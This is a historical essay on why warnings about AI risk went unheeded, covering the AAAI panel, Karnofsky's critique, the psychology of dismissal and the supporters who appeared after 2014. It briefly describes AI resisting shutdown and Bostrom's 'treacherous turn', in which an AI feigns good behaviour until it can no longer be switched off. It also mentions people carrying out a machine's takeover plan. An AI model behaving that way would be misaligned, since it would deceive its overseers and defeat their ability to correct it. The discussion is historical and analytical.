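In the 2000s nobody could demonstrate any part of the theory, because machines were nowhere near human ability. The computer scientist Bart Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that robots of the time could not really see or hear, and that even Stanley, a driverless car that won a desert race in 2005, drove around "blind". Programs often had badly chosen goals, but they had too little power to do much damage, and programmers could correct them quickly. No program resisted being switched off, because none could take that possibility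 into account. The theory's advocates could reasonably reply that by the time a machine was able to resist, it would be late to start looking for a solution. But that reply also made the theory hard to test, which gave sceptics a fair reason to doubt it.

Someone who thought each of the three claims as likely as not, supposing the earlier ones were true, would put the whole danger at

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%,

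which is a little more than the ten per cent that alarmed Rabi in 1939. At one chance in ten for each, it would be 0.1%. With so little to observe, two sensible people could differ by a factor of 125 and neither could prove the other wrong.

### The experts reassure the public

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to consider the long-term effects of AI, which he co-chaired with Selman. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, who had built Stanley (listed in Wallach and Allen's 2009 blog post, *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). All were established researchers, and none came from the Singularity Institute. They met at Asilomar in February 2009, partly in homage to the biologists who had met there in 1975.

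The chairs stressed that their situation differed from that of the biologists, who had met during a pause in fast-moving experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted more attention on nearer problems, such as the risk that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to write malicious software, which the panel thought had not yet happened.

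Panel members did think it would be valuable to study how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and find out how likely it was. But it is odd to recommend both studying how likely something is and telling the public that it is unlikely. The only reason the interim report gave for the scientists' lack of concern was the field's slow progress. Selman later summarised the feeling as "no high urgency for immediate action", because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist.

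David Krueger saw something similar as a junior AI researcher. Before 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that senior researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded in *Facing AI extinction* that the reasons were mostly cultural. After several waves of hype, researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and they dismissed outsiders' worries as science fiction without knowing the arguments very well. This is one person's recollection, but it fits pluralistic ignorance fairly closely, since he took his colleagues' calm as evidence that they had good reasons for it. They also had a better reason to be calm, because nobody on the panel could see a path from existing programs to the machine Good had described, and at the time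 there may not have been an obvious one.

### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky was harder for the institute to dismiss than the panel, because he had read the institute's arguments. Many of GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute. GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but that the institute was not a good place to give money. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that they in particular could do anything about it.

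In May 2012 Karnofsky explained his objections at length on LessWrong. He thought even a Friendly superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, and was more pessimistic about it than the people he was criticising. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that its goal was safe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He called this one "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

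He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool could help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent. The institute seemed to assume that any general AI would be an agent, and he could find nothing it had published that explained why.

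Finally, he found the scenario too specific. He thought less general AI might first change the world so much that existing theories would be useless, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He also thought a successful AI might turn out friendly without a separate theory, because programmers judged the intelligence of ordinary software by whether it gave useful answers. He gave the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals less than a 10% chance of mattering.

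Yudkowsky first replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He agreed that a tool might be somewhat safer, but said that designing one correctly was not much easier than designing a safe agent. He summed up the outlook people needed as "Most math kills you, safe math is rare and hard", which probably convinced few people who didn't already know what he meant. Other readers put the objection more plainly. One pointed out that people might follow a clever machine's complicated plan without understanding it, and so carry out the takeover themselves. Another, who ran computer systems for a living, described writing programs to answer a question, then letting them act once their answers were reliable, so that they needed less attention. AI companies later did much the same with their chatbots. Karnofsky had already written that if people were going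 to build agents in a race for power, they would be unlikely to stop to use the institute's theory, and that the remedy was security to prevent them from building agents.

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, 22% of its budget that year. It published little for its size. Supporters named Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers, but neither had publicly endorsed its specific views, and Karnofsky suspected from their talks that they disagreed. Staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were more rational than other people, but they lacked the achievements he would have expected if they were. He thought this belief encouraged them to blame listeners' reasoning when an argument failed to persuade, instead of improving the argument.

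Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", a trick in which someone gets you to hand over your wallet by promising an enormous reward that you can't quite rule out. The institute's staff agreed with him and said they didn't use the argument.

The institute took the criticism well. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, read a draft and said that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. He had arrived as a research fellow in September 2011 with no management experience, and found that he could solve most management problems by reading what experts advised and doing it. When he phoned the institute's official advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Several people on the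 site noted that the missing procedures were in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't managed to either.

This is the best evidence from the period that the warnings went unheeded partly because of the people giving them. Karnofsky had noticed the danger, accepted much of the case and ranked extinction risks as a promising cause for donors, but he still wouldn't fund the only group he knew of that was working on the risk from AI. He had also spent far longer on the subject than most people would, so the absurdity heuristic can't explain his refusal, though it may explain why others laughed.

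### Recruits instead of the public

The institute wanted more people to hear about AI risk, and its staff listed "evangelism" among their activities in 2011, but they were mostly looking for donors and future colleagues rather than trying to inform the public. Yudkowsky explained why at a meeting with Karnofsky and others in October 2013, after the institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem and he didn't expect that to change, so his group would have to do the work itself. According to the transcript (MIRI 2013), he wanted a community of people who would do the research themselves, more than people who would influence others.

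He reasoned that safety had to be part of a system's design from the beginning. If a careless project was about to finish a dangerous AI thirty years later, handing its leaders theorems would not help. The only project worth helping would be one whose leaders had been worried from the start, far more worried than anybody then running an AI project. He thought a few exceptional mathematicians might prove a theorem that a million frightened members of the public could not. Muehlhauser added that he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" on the problem, and that technical research attracted them and interested universities more easily than work on strategy did.

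The institute's staff were also afraid of helping the wrong people. When Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that they prove their ability by selling something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software, they replied that releasing knowledge useful for building general AI could work directly against their mission, which required safe AI to come first. Karnofsky thought they were overestimating this danger. Publicity carried a similar risk, because someone who hears that a machine will be the last invention humanity needs may decide to build it. The institute's own conference had already helped one group trying to do so. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, met Thiel through the 2010 Summit, and he became one of their first investors. Both founders took the dangers seriously, so helping them may have been better than the alternatives, but it did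 speed up the building of AI.

Szilard had faced the same difficulty when he wanted to warn physicists about the chain reaction without telling Germany. But he needed a few dozen physicists to cooperate, and he could reach most of them by letter or cable. The institute had no comparable group to contact, since nobody knew who would build a superintelligence or when.

The advocates' search for a few gifted recruits also shaped how they wrote. Yudkowsky had spent about two years on a long series of essays about clear thinking, partly to find and train people who could follow the argument about AI. In 2010 he began publishing novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction for the same purpose, and Muehlhauser considered it surprisingly good at attracting mathematicians and computer scientists. Readers who liked this material often liked it very much, but others saw it as one more reason not to take the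 institute seriously.

The vocabulary had a similar effect. "Friendly AI" was a technical term that sounded like the name of a children's toy. At the 2013 meeting Muehlhauser said he hoped to learn about "the distribution of worse-than-paperclipping AIs around Friendly AIs in mind design space". He meant, roughly, that an AI that almost shared human values might be worse than one that ignored them, and he wanted to know how easily designers could build the first kind by accident. Everyone in the room probably understood him, but people who talk mostly to each other tend to stop noticing which words need explaining. Karnofsky's complaint that he could not find a clear statement of the argument suggests that this had happened.

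The word "Singularity" probably did more damage. It tied the institute to Kurzweil, who used it for a coming age of abundance and very long lives, and the AAAI panel discussed his utopia and the fear of robots together as radical views held by futurists and science-fiction authors. Many in the circle had other unusual interests, such as having their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival. In 2011 the visiting fellows were thinking about why nobody has seen aliens, and the institute's president had a plan for a panel of experts to sort out the science of diet. None of this weakened the argument about AI, but a busy professor deciding whether to spend a weekend on it had to judge by what he saw first, which was these associations and interests.

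The incident that drew the most mockery began in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky angrily deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for years. He later said that he had not believed the argument, and had objected to someone publishing an idea that they themselves thought could harm its readers. The ban made outsiders think that everyone on the site was terrified of the argument, which became known as "Roko's basilisk". Many of them never heard anything else about LessWrong.

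At the 2013 meeting, the visitors questioned the recruiting plan. One, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that mathematicians had the right skills, and thought safety work could come later in a system's development if there was more of it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody understood the inner workings of its methods. He guessed that within 10 or 20 years Google might build a system that could see about as well as people. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable putting such a system inside a Friendly AI, as long as it only reported what it saw and made no decisions.

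The plan required the institute, or people who already thought like its staff, to build the machine. If a large company built it instead, the opinions of ordinary AI researchers would matter a great deal, and the institute had mostly given up on persuading them. Still, Selman estimated that about five years after Asilomar, a "good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed this mainly to machines beginning to see and hear, thanks to neural networks, an approach that many researchers had abandoned and whose success researchers in the field had not predicted.

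## Why advocates thought they were not believed: the psychology and its evidence

Karnofsky had complained that the Singularity Institute's supporters blamed their listeners' reasoning when an argument failed to persuade. Between 2006 and 2017, Yudkowsky and a few others published several explanations of why people dismiss warnings about new technology, drawing partly on well-known experiments and partly on their own experience. The evidence for these explanations varies a lot, and some of them contradict each other.

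### Absurd, or just silly

Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) accepted that rejecting absurd-sounding claims usually works, since eggs don't unscramble themselves and most things fall. He thought it misleads people when they have better information but can't bring themselves to use it. Someone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however odd a rising object looks. He also thought the habit was useless for predicting the distant future, because too much changes in fifty years. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had said that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic.

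Yudkowsky claimed that people who cried "Absurd!" over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". One reader replied that absurd-sounding things that later happened are a very selective sample. Another pointed out that the damage depends on how confident the dismissal is, which some arithmetic bears out. Suppose ten claims sound absurd and one of them turns out to be true. A simple way to score a forecaster is to multiply together the probabilities he gave to what actually happened. If he gave each claim a 1% chance, he scores

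0.99⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.009.

A forecaster who gave each claim a 10% chance scores 0.039, about four times the dismissive forecaster's score. One who took "I don't know" to mean 50% scores only 0.001. The dismissive forecaster would score lower than 0.001 only if he gave each claim less than about a one-in-a-thousand chance. So the feeling that a claim is absurd seems to be a decent reason to doubt it, but not to be nearly certain it is false.

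Yudkowsky had no experiment to support the absurdity heuristic, but it is a plausible guess. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, proposed another plausible version on the university's blog Practical Ethics. Newspapers had just illustrated the launch of a Cambridge project on existential risk with pictures of red-eyed robots. He thought people were applying a broader "silliness heuristic". A claim can seem silly because it sounds false, makes no practical difference to the listener, is believed by low-status people, or is politically unwelcome. Only the first reason bears on whether the danger is real. Silliness also spreads by association, so a sober argument about AI seems sillier because it resembles a film.

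Sandberg considered several ways round the problem and saw drawbacks in all of them. Researchers could use a dull phrase such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then nobody would care about the results. They could talk only to important people, but he thought such people were often more worried than others about looking foolish. He preferred to lead listeners slowly from one sensible claim to the next, but warned that this might take a lifetime. He also accepted that people need a filter, since nobody should fund research into, for example, the risk from summoning demons. He thought AI was different because experts disagreed about it, but most people would dismiss the idea before finding that out.

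### Famous names and floods

Experiments support the other explanations. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) began with the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether letters such as R appear more often at the start of an English word or in third place. Most chose the start, since "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park", but R is more common in third place. In another experiment, people listened to a list of names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the group with the famous names was larger.

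The letter experiment hasn't held up very well. Tversky and Kahneman used five consonants that are all more common in third place than in first, although most consonants are not. In 1998 Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in German and found that people's estimates followed the true frequencies fairly closely, except that they overestimated rare letters and underestimated common ones. Other researchers have successfully repeated Tversky and Kahneman's separate experiment with names, so the heuristic itself seems to be real.

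It also appears to affect judgements of danger. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and ranked murder above diabetes as a cause of death. A follow-up study compared these errors with how often two newspapers reported each kind of death, and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. The correlations don't prove that the coverage caused the errors, because the newspapers and the public may both have been responding to how dramatic a death was.

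Yudkowsky cited research on floods to explain how people judge dangers they have never seen. The geographer Robert Kates reported in 1962 that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience", and seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that could happen. Yudkowsky suggested that people might likewise underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened. His suggestion is reasonable, but the study of causes of death found that people exaggerate rare dangers that make the news. Availability could therefore produce too little concern about AI before a dramatic accident and too much afterwards.

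### Two thousand birds

Even someone who believes a warning may not respond to how large the danger is. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, whatever number they read.

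This famous result should be treated with caution. Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on wildlife. The questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population, and respondents could reasonably have considered all three small. The economist Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found that in most of them people did offer more money for larger benefits.

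They don't usually offer proportionately more, though. In a study of drinking water that Yudkowsky described, a risk of death about 600 times as high raised what people would pay from $3.78 to $15.23, or about four times. If payment rises as some power *b* of the number of deaths, then

600ᵇ = 4, so *b* ≈ 0.22.

A thousandfold increase in deaths would then multiply payment by about 4.5. Applying a formula about tap water to human extinction is a big extrapolation, but it would imply that a disaster that killed eight billion people would seem only about 4.5 times as important as one that killed eight million.

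Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published some in 2019. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity, and one that killed everyone. Most people thought extinction was the worst outcome, but only a minority thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from nothing to 80%. More did when asked to consider the long-term future. This looks like insensitivity to scale, but it may also be a moral view, since someone who cares mostly about people already alive makes no mistake in finding the deaths of the first 80% worse.

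### Tomorrow and next year

Many warnings about AI concerned dangers decades away. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope argued in 1998 that people think more abstractly about distant events. They asked students to imagine doing ordinary activities, such as reading a science-fiction book, either the next day or the next year, and to describe them. Students tended to write about how they would do an activity if it was set for the next day, and why they would do it if it was set for the next year. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky, later used this research to explain why people discuss future technology so idealistically and carelessly.

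A 2015 analysis by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues pooled many experiments and found that distance had a moderate effect on how abstractly people think. It is less clear that thinking abstractly makes people worry less. In 2002 Michael Sagristano, Trope and Liberman asked people to value bets they would play either soon or two months later. For the later bets, people paid more attention to the size of the prize and less to the odds. If people judge dangers the same way, an unlikely catastrophe should alarm them more when it is far off.

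Survey evidence on climate change is also mixed. Alexa Spence and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who felt climate change was closer to them were generally more concerned. But people who expected it to do serious harm in poor countries, far from Britain, were also more willing to act.

While fundraising, Yudkowsky noticed that supporters who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to give "next year" when that year came. The delay may have more to do with money than with AI, since charities with much more immediate aims probably hear the same thing.

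### Smoke in the room

The experiment that advocates relied on most tested how people respond to a danger they can see. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students at Columbia University fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let artificial smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups, or 38%, although some of the students were coughing. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

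Three people ought to do better than one. If each had been as likely to act as a student alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of the groups. The samples were small (the 10% was one student out of ten), but the differences are too large to be mostly luck.

Yudkowsky attributed this to pluralistic ignorance among students who were afraid of looking panicky. Latané and Darley gave more weight to another explanation, that other people's calm changes what a person believes. In interviews afterwards, the students who had stayed in the room said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. They suggested steam or the air conditioning, and two separately guessed that it was a gas to make them tell the truth. They may have given these explanations to avoid embarrassment.

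The two explanations differ on whether people who hear a warning are already worried. If embarrassment holds them back, many of them are already worried, and an anonymous poll should show it. If other people's calm has convinced them that they are safe, the poll will show little worry.

Later research has confirmed that people are generally less likely to help when others are present, but the effect has limits. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the effect was weaker when the situation was clearly dangerous. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 street disputes in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. These studies are mostly about helping a stranger rather than escaping danger oneself, but they suggest that people stayed in their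 seats partly because the smoke was ambiguous.

Some evidence suggests that pluralistic ignorance occurs on a national scale. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported that 66% to 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, but that people guessed the figure was around 40%. Advocates of AI safety could use the same test, asking people how worried they are and how worried they think everybody else is.

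### An alarm that never rings

Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) to explain why people put off work on AI safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly everything the human mind can.

Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a real fire, so he reasoned that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who sit still in the smoke will get up for the alarm. If they had stayed because they thought a fire was too unlikely, they should have been even less willing to move for an alarm. He concluded that what people mainly learn from an alarm is that they can leave without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

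Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would do this for AGI before somebody had built one. There would be many signs that AGI was coming, but people could always explain them away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people partly learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had recently beaten the best players of the board game Go, as a sign of broader progress, but anybody could say that Go had turned out to be easy too.

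Yudkowsky thought researchers couldn't sound the alarm either. Many of them said AGI was far away because they didn't know how to build it and because their own work was hard. He replied that both things would remain true until shortly before AGI arrived, since people at the frontier always work on whatever is still difficult. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told Orville that it was fifty years away.

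Yudkowsky also described a conference at which most of a panel of leading researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no robot would unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no program would reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a computer can tell what a word like "it" refers to in a tricky sentence. Programs passed 80% in 2019, so the second prediction seems to have held, though only just. Yudkowsky argued that people who could say so little about the next two years shouldn't have been so sure about the next several decades.

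Yudkowsky found more evidence in a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of this within 44 years, while those asked when machines could take over every *occupation* said 121 years. Yudkowsky thought they were giving whatever answer seemed socially acceptable. A reader of the essay suggested a more mundane explanation: the second group had first worked through a series of increasingly difficult jobs and wanted each date to be later than the one before. Either explanation would mean the forecasts had little value.

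Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky suggested a test for readers who felt too uncertain to act. He asked them to imagine that everyone on Earth shared their estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by some date, and agreed on what to do about it. If acting then felt much easier, their hesitation hadn't really been about the date. The test isn't quite fair, because other people's agreement can also make an action more useful. A company that slows down by itself may achieve little, but it would achieve much more if its competitors slowed down too.

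Katja Grace, who had studied Szilard's case for MIRI, agreed with about half of the essay but doubted that real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky described (Grace 2021). In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors don't leave even though a fire alarm is ringing. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do. She also mentioned the 1979 Woolworths fire, in which ten people died in the shop's restaurant. By some accounts they had been reluctant to leave before finishing their meals or paying, though she wasn't sure how good the evidence was.

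Grace accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger, but not that it paralyses them until an alarm goes off. Societies have come to worry about many things without one. Evidence builds up, a few people risk looking foolish, and each of them makes it a little easier for the next. She admitted that this process might be too slow for AI, but advocates can try to make it less embarrassing to speak early. Her account also fits the history of asteroid warnings. The comet that hit Jupiter did a good deal to get the danger taken seriously, but only after years of briefings and reports.

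### A checklist for Cassandras

While Yudkowsky was explaining why people ignore warnings, two former White House officials, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, tried to work out which warnings deserve attention. They named the heroes of their 2017 book, *Warnings*, after Cassandra, the woman in Greek myth who could see the future but whom nobody believed. The book has a checklist of 24 factors under four headings. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, noted that Clarke and Eddy meant the checklist as a guide to judgement rather than a formula. The table gives some of the factors, mostly as Clarke explained them to Big Think.

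| Heading | What to look for |
| --- | --- |
| The warning | The harm has never happened before, sounds ridiculous or would require enormous changes |
| The audience | Nobody is clearly in charge, or the people in charge have other plans or can't follow the data |
| The forecaster | A recognised expert who relies on data, feels responsible for speaking up and typically has never predicted a disaster before |
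| The critics | They dismiss the warning without showing that the data are wrong, or they have money at stake |

Clarke considered the forecaster the most important of the four. He told MIT News that real Cassandras show their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong.

The checklist mixes up whether a warning is true with why people would ignore it. A forecaster's expertise is some evidence that the warning is true. But a ridiculous-sounding claim and a distracted audience only help to explain why people would ignore the warning. People would ignore a false warning for the same reasons, so it could also meet those two criteria.

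Clarke and Eddy chose AI as one of seven current dangers and Yudkowsky as the person warning about it. In an article based on the book, they called him "a divisive figure" and reported that he was fairly sure he would fail. They asked whether he was a modern Cassandra, but didn't answer. He only partly fits Clarke's description of one. He felt responsible for giving the warning, but he had no data showing that the danger was growing, and it wasn't his first prediction of disaster. He had once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to a Guardian review that Currier (2025) reposted in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. He had also once put a 90% chance on somebody developing AI between 2005 and 2025, a forecast he called "complete gibberish" in his 2008 chapter.

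Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) found the book's account of Yudkowsky's views on AI fairly good, but objected to a claim that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, when fewer than half did. The reviewer, a professional investor, also tried the book's checklist on Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the cases the book is based on. An analyst named Harry Markopolos had taken his calculations to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times without success. The reviewer scored the forecaster high, the audience moderate, and the warning and critics low, and concluded that the case would have received somewhat low priority under the checklist.

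A bigger problem is where the checklist came from. Clarke and Eddy drew it from seven past cases in which the forecaster had been right. That can show what successful forecasters have in common, but not how many mistaken ones have it too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of 1,000 warnings are true, and that 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones fit the profile. Then 9 true warnings and 198 false ones fit it, and a warning that fits has a

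9 / (9 + 198) ≈ 4%

chance of being true. That is four times better than picking a warning at random, but it is still wrong 96% of the time. Studying only the successes gives the 90% and leaves out the 20%. The investor made the same complaint from experience, since thousands of competent people warn that some company or other is in trouble, and the ones who turn out to be right don't look very different beforehand.

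Hindsight also makes warnings that proved right look more obvious. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cited in 2008, 24% of people who knew only what a city had known thought it should have taken precautions against a flood at a drawbridge. Among those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% thought so, and telling people to ignore the outcome made no real difference. Yudkowsky pointed out that preventing the *Challenger* shuttle disaster would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious as the one about its seals.

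Advocates have not always applied that lesson to their own examples. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* discusses a chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book that uses the *Titanic* and Chernobyl to show how people play down catastrophic risks. The Guardian's reviewer answered with the Y2K computer bug and Malthus's predictions of overpopulation. Y2K is an awkward counterexample, because programmers worked hard to prevent it, and a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards.

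### From the laboratory to the public

None of the classic experiments measured beliefs about AI, and several of the biases they found would make people more afraid of it. Tversky and Kahneman showed that adding details can make a story seem more likely, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In another experiment, business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance covering the whole trip. By the same reasoning, a detailed story about a machine that takes over the world should seem more plausible than a general warning about AI.

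Films could make people more or less likely to believe a warning. *The Terminator* makes it easy to imagine a war with machines, so the availability heuristic should make people think one is more likely. Sandberg thought such pictures made the subject look silly, and Clarke gave the same explanation for why people laugh about asteroids. Perhaps films affect different people differently, but an explanation that fits both belief and disbelief explains very little.

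People's feelings about a technology also affect how risky they think it is. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people who were told about a technology's benefits rated its risks lower, although the information wasn't about risk. Yudkowsky recognised this in himself. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the most from AI and wasn't at all anxious about it. So a popular AI product might make people less worried about AI, even if it also showed that the technology was advancing quickly.

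The experiments also lasted minutes, while people have had decades to think about AI and discuss it. Showing that a bias exists doesn't show that it caused a particular person's doubts, which may have had good reasons behind them. Yudkowsky knew this, and wrote in 2008 that people should deal with their opponents' factual errors before discussing their psychology. He added that anyone who knows about biases can easily find one in every argument they dislike.

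### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are more useful if they yield predictions. The table lists roughly what each one implies for AI and what would count against it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absurdity | Belief rises once people see machines doing things that used to sound impossible | People use such machines every day and still dismiss the danger as absurd |
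| Silliness | Respected supporters help more than better arguments do | Famous scientists give their support and little changes |
| Availability | Concern jumps after a dramatic, widely reported incident and then fades | Concern grows steadily without one |
| Insensitivity to scale | A warning of extinction moves people little more than a warning of a smaller disaster | People rank extinction far above smaller dangers |
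| Distance | AI becomes a higher priority as the expected date gets closer | Experts bring their dates forward and the public's priorities don't change |
| Pluralistic ignorance | People are more worried than they think others are, and act once they learn the truth | Polls show widespread worry, everybody hears about it, and few people act |
| No fire alarm (Yudkowsky) | Leading researchers still disagree in public just before AGI arrives | A single event gets nearly everyone to agree that it is time to act |
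| Gradual concern (Grace) | Concern builds in steps as evidence accumulates and more people speak up | Concern stays flat for years while the evidence improves |

Some evidence fits both these explanations and the possibility that the doubters were being sensible. Doubters who were simply waiting for evidence would also change their minds as machines improved, as Selman said many AI researchers did after neural networks learned to see and hear. Knowing whether doubters had understood the argument before they rejected it would help separate the two possibilities. Karnofsky had understood it, but Krueger said most of his own colleagues had not.

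## Famous supporters, scornful researchers and the case for disbelief, 2014 to 2022

Sandberg had suggested that a claim can seem silly because low-status people believe it. From 2014 the warning about AI had some very high-status supporters, which ought to have helped if he was right.

In May of that year the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two other physicists wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he compared building AI to summoning a demon, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

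*Superintelligence* mostly set out, in careful academic prose, the argument that the Singularity Institute had been making for years. One of the more troubling steps in that argument, which Bostrom named the "treacherous turn", was that an AI with the wrong goal would do best to behave well while people could still switch it off, and to pursue its real goal only once they couldn't. If he was right, years of good behaviour would not prove that a system was safe. The idea also made it even harder to say what evidence would prove Bostrom wrong.

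Other advocates wanted researchers to talk without publicity. Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had recently helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which brought leading AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. To encourage frank discussion, the organisers kept journalists out and told participants not to repeat each other's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

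Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, FHI, wrote the first draft, according to FHI. The letter called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and did not mention extinction. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists the president of the AAAI and all three founders of DeepMind among the first 70 or so signatories. Eric Horvitz also signed, six years after his panel suggested reassuring the public. More than 5,000 people eventually signed.

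Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, about 20 times what the Singularity Institute had been spending in a year. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". So the researchers' support and Musk's money each helped to attract the other. It is harder to tell how many researchers the meeting had convinced of anything alarming, because someone who only wanted driverless cars to be reliable could also sign the letter.

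### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had sat on Horvitz's panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, was tired of hearing about Musk and Hawking. In February 2015 he told an interviewer that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both problems might become pressing in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to start working on them. He made the comparison again at a conference a year later, saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

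The short version leaves out Ng's reasons, which were better than the joke and reasonable in 2015. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he pointed out that translation programs had read nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people did. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was also more worried about machines taking jobs.

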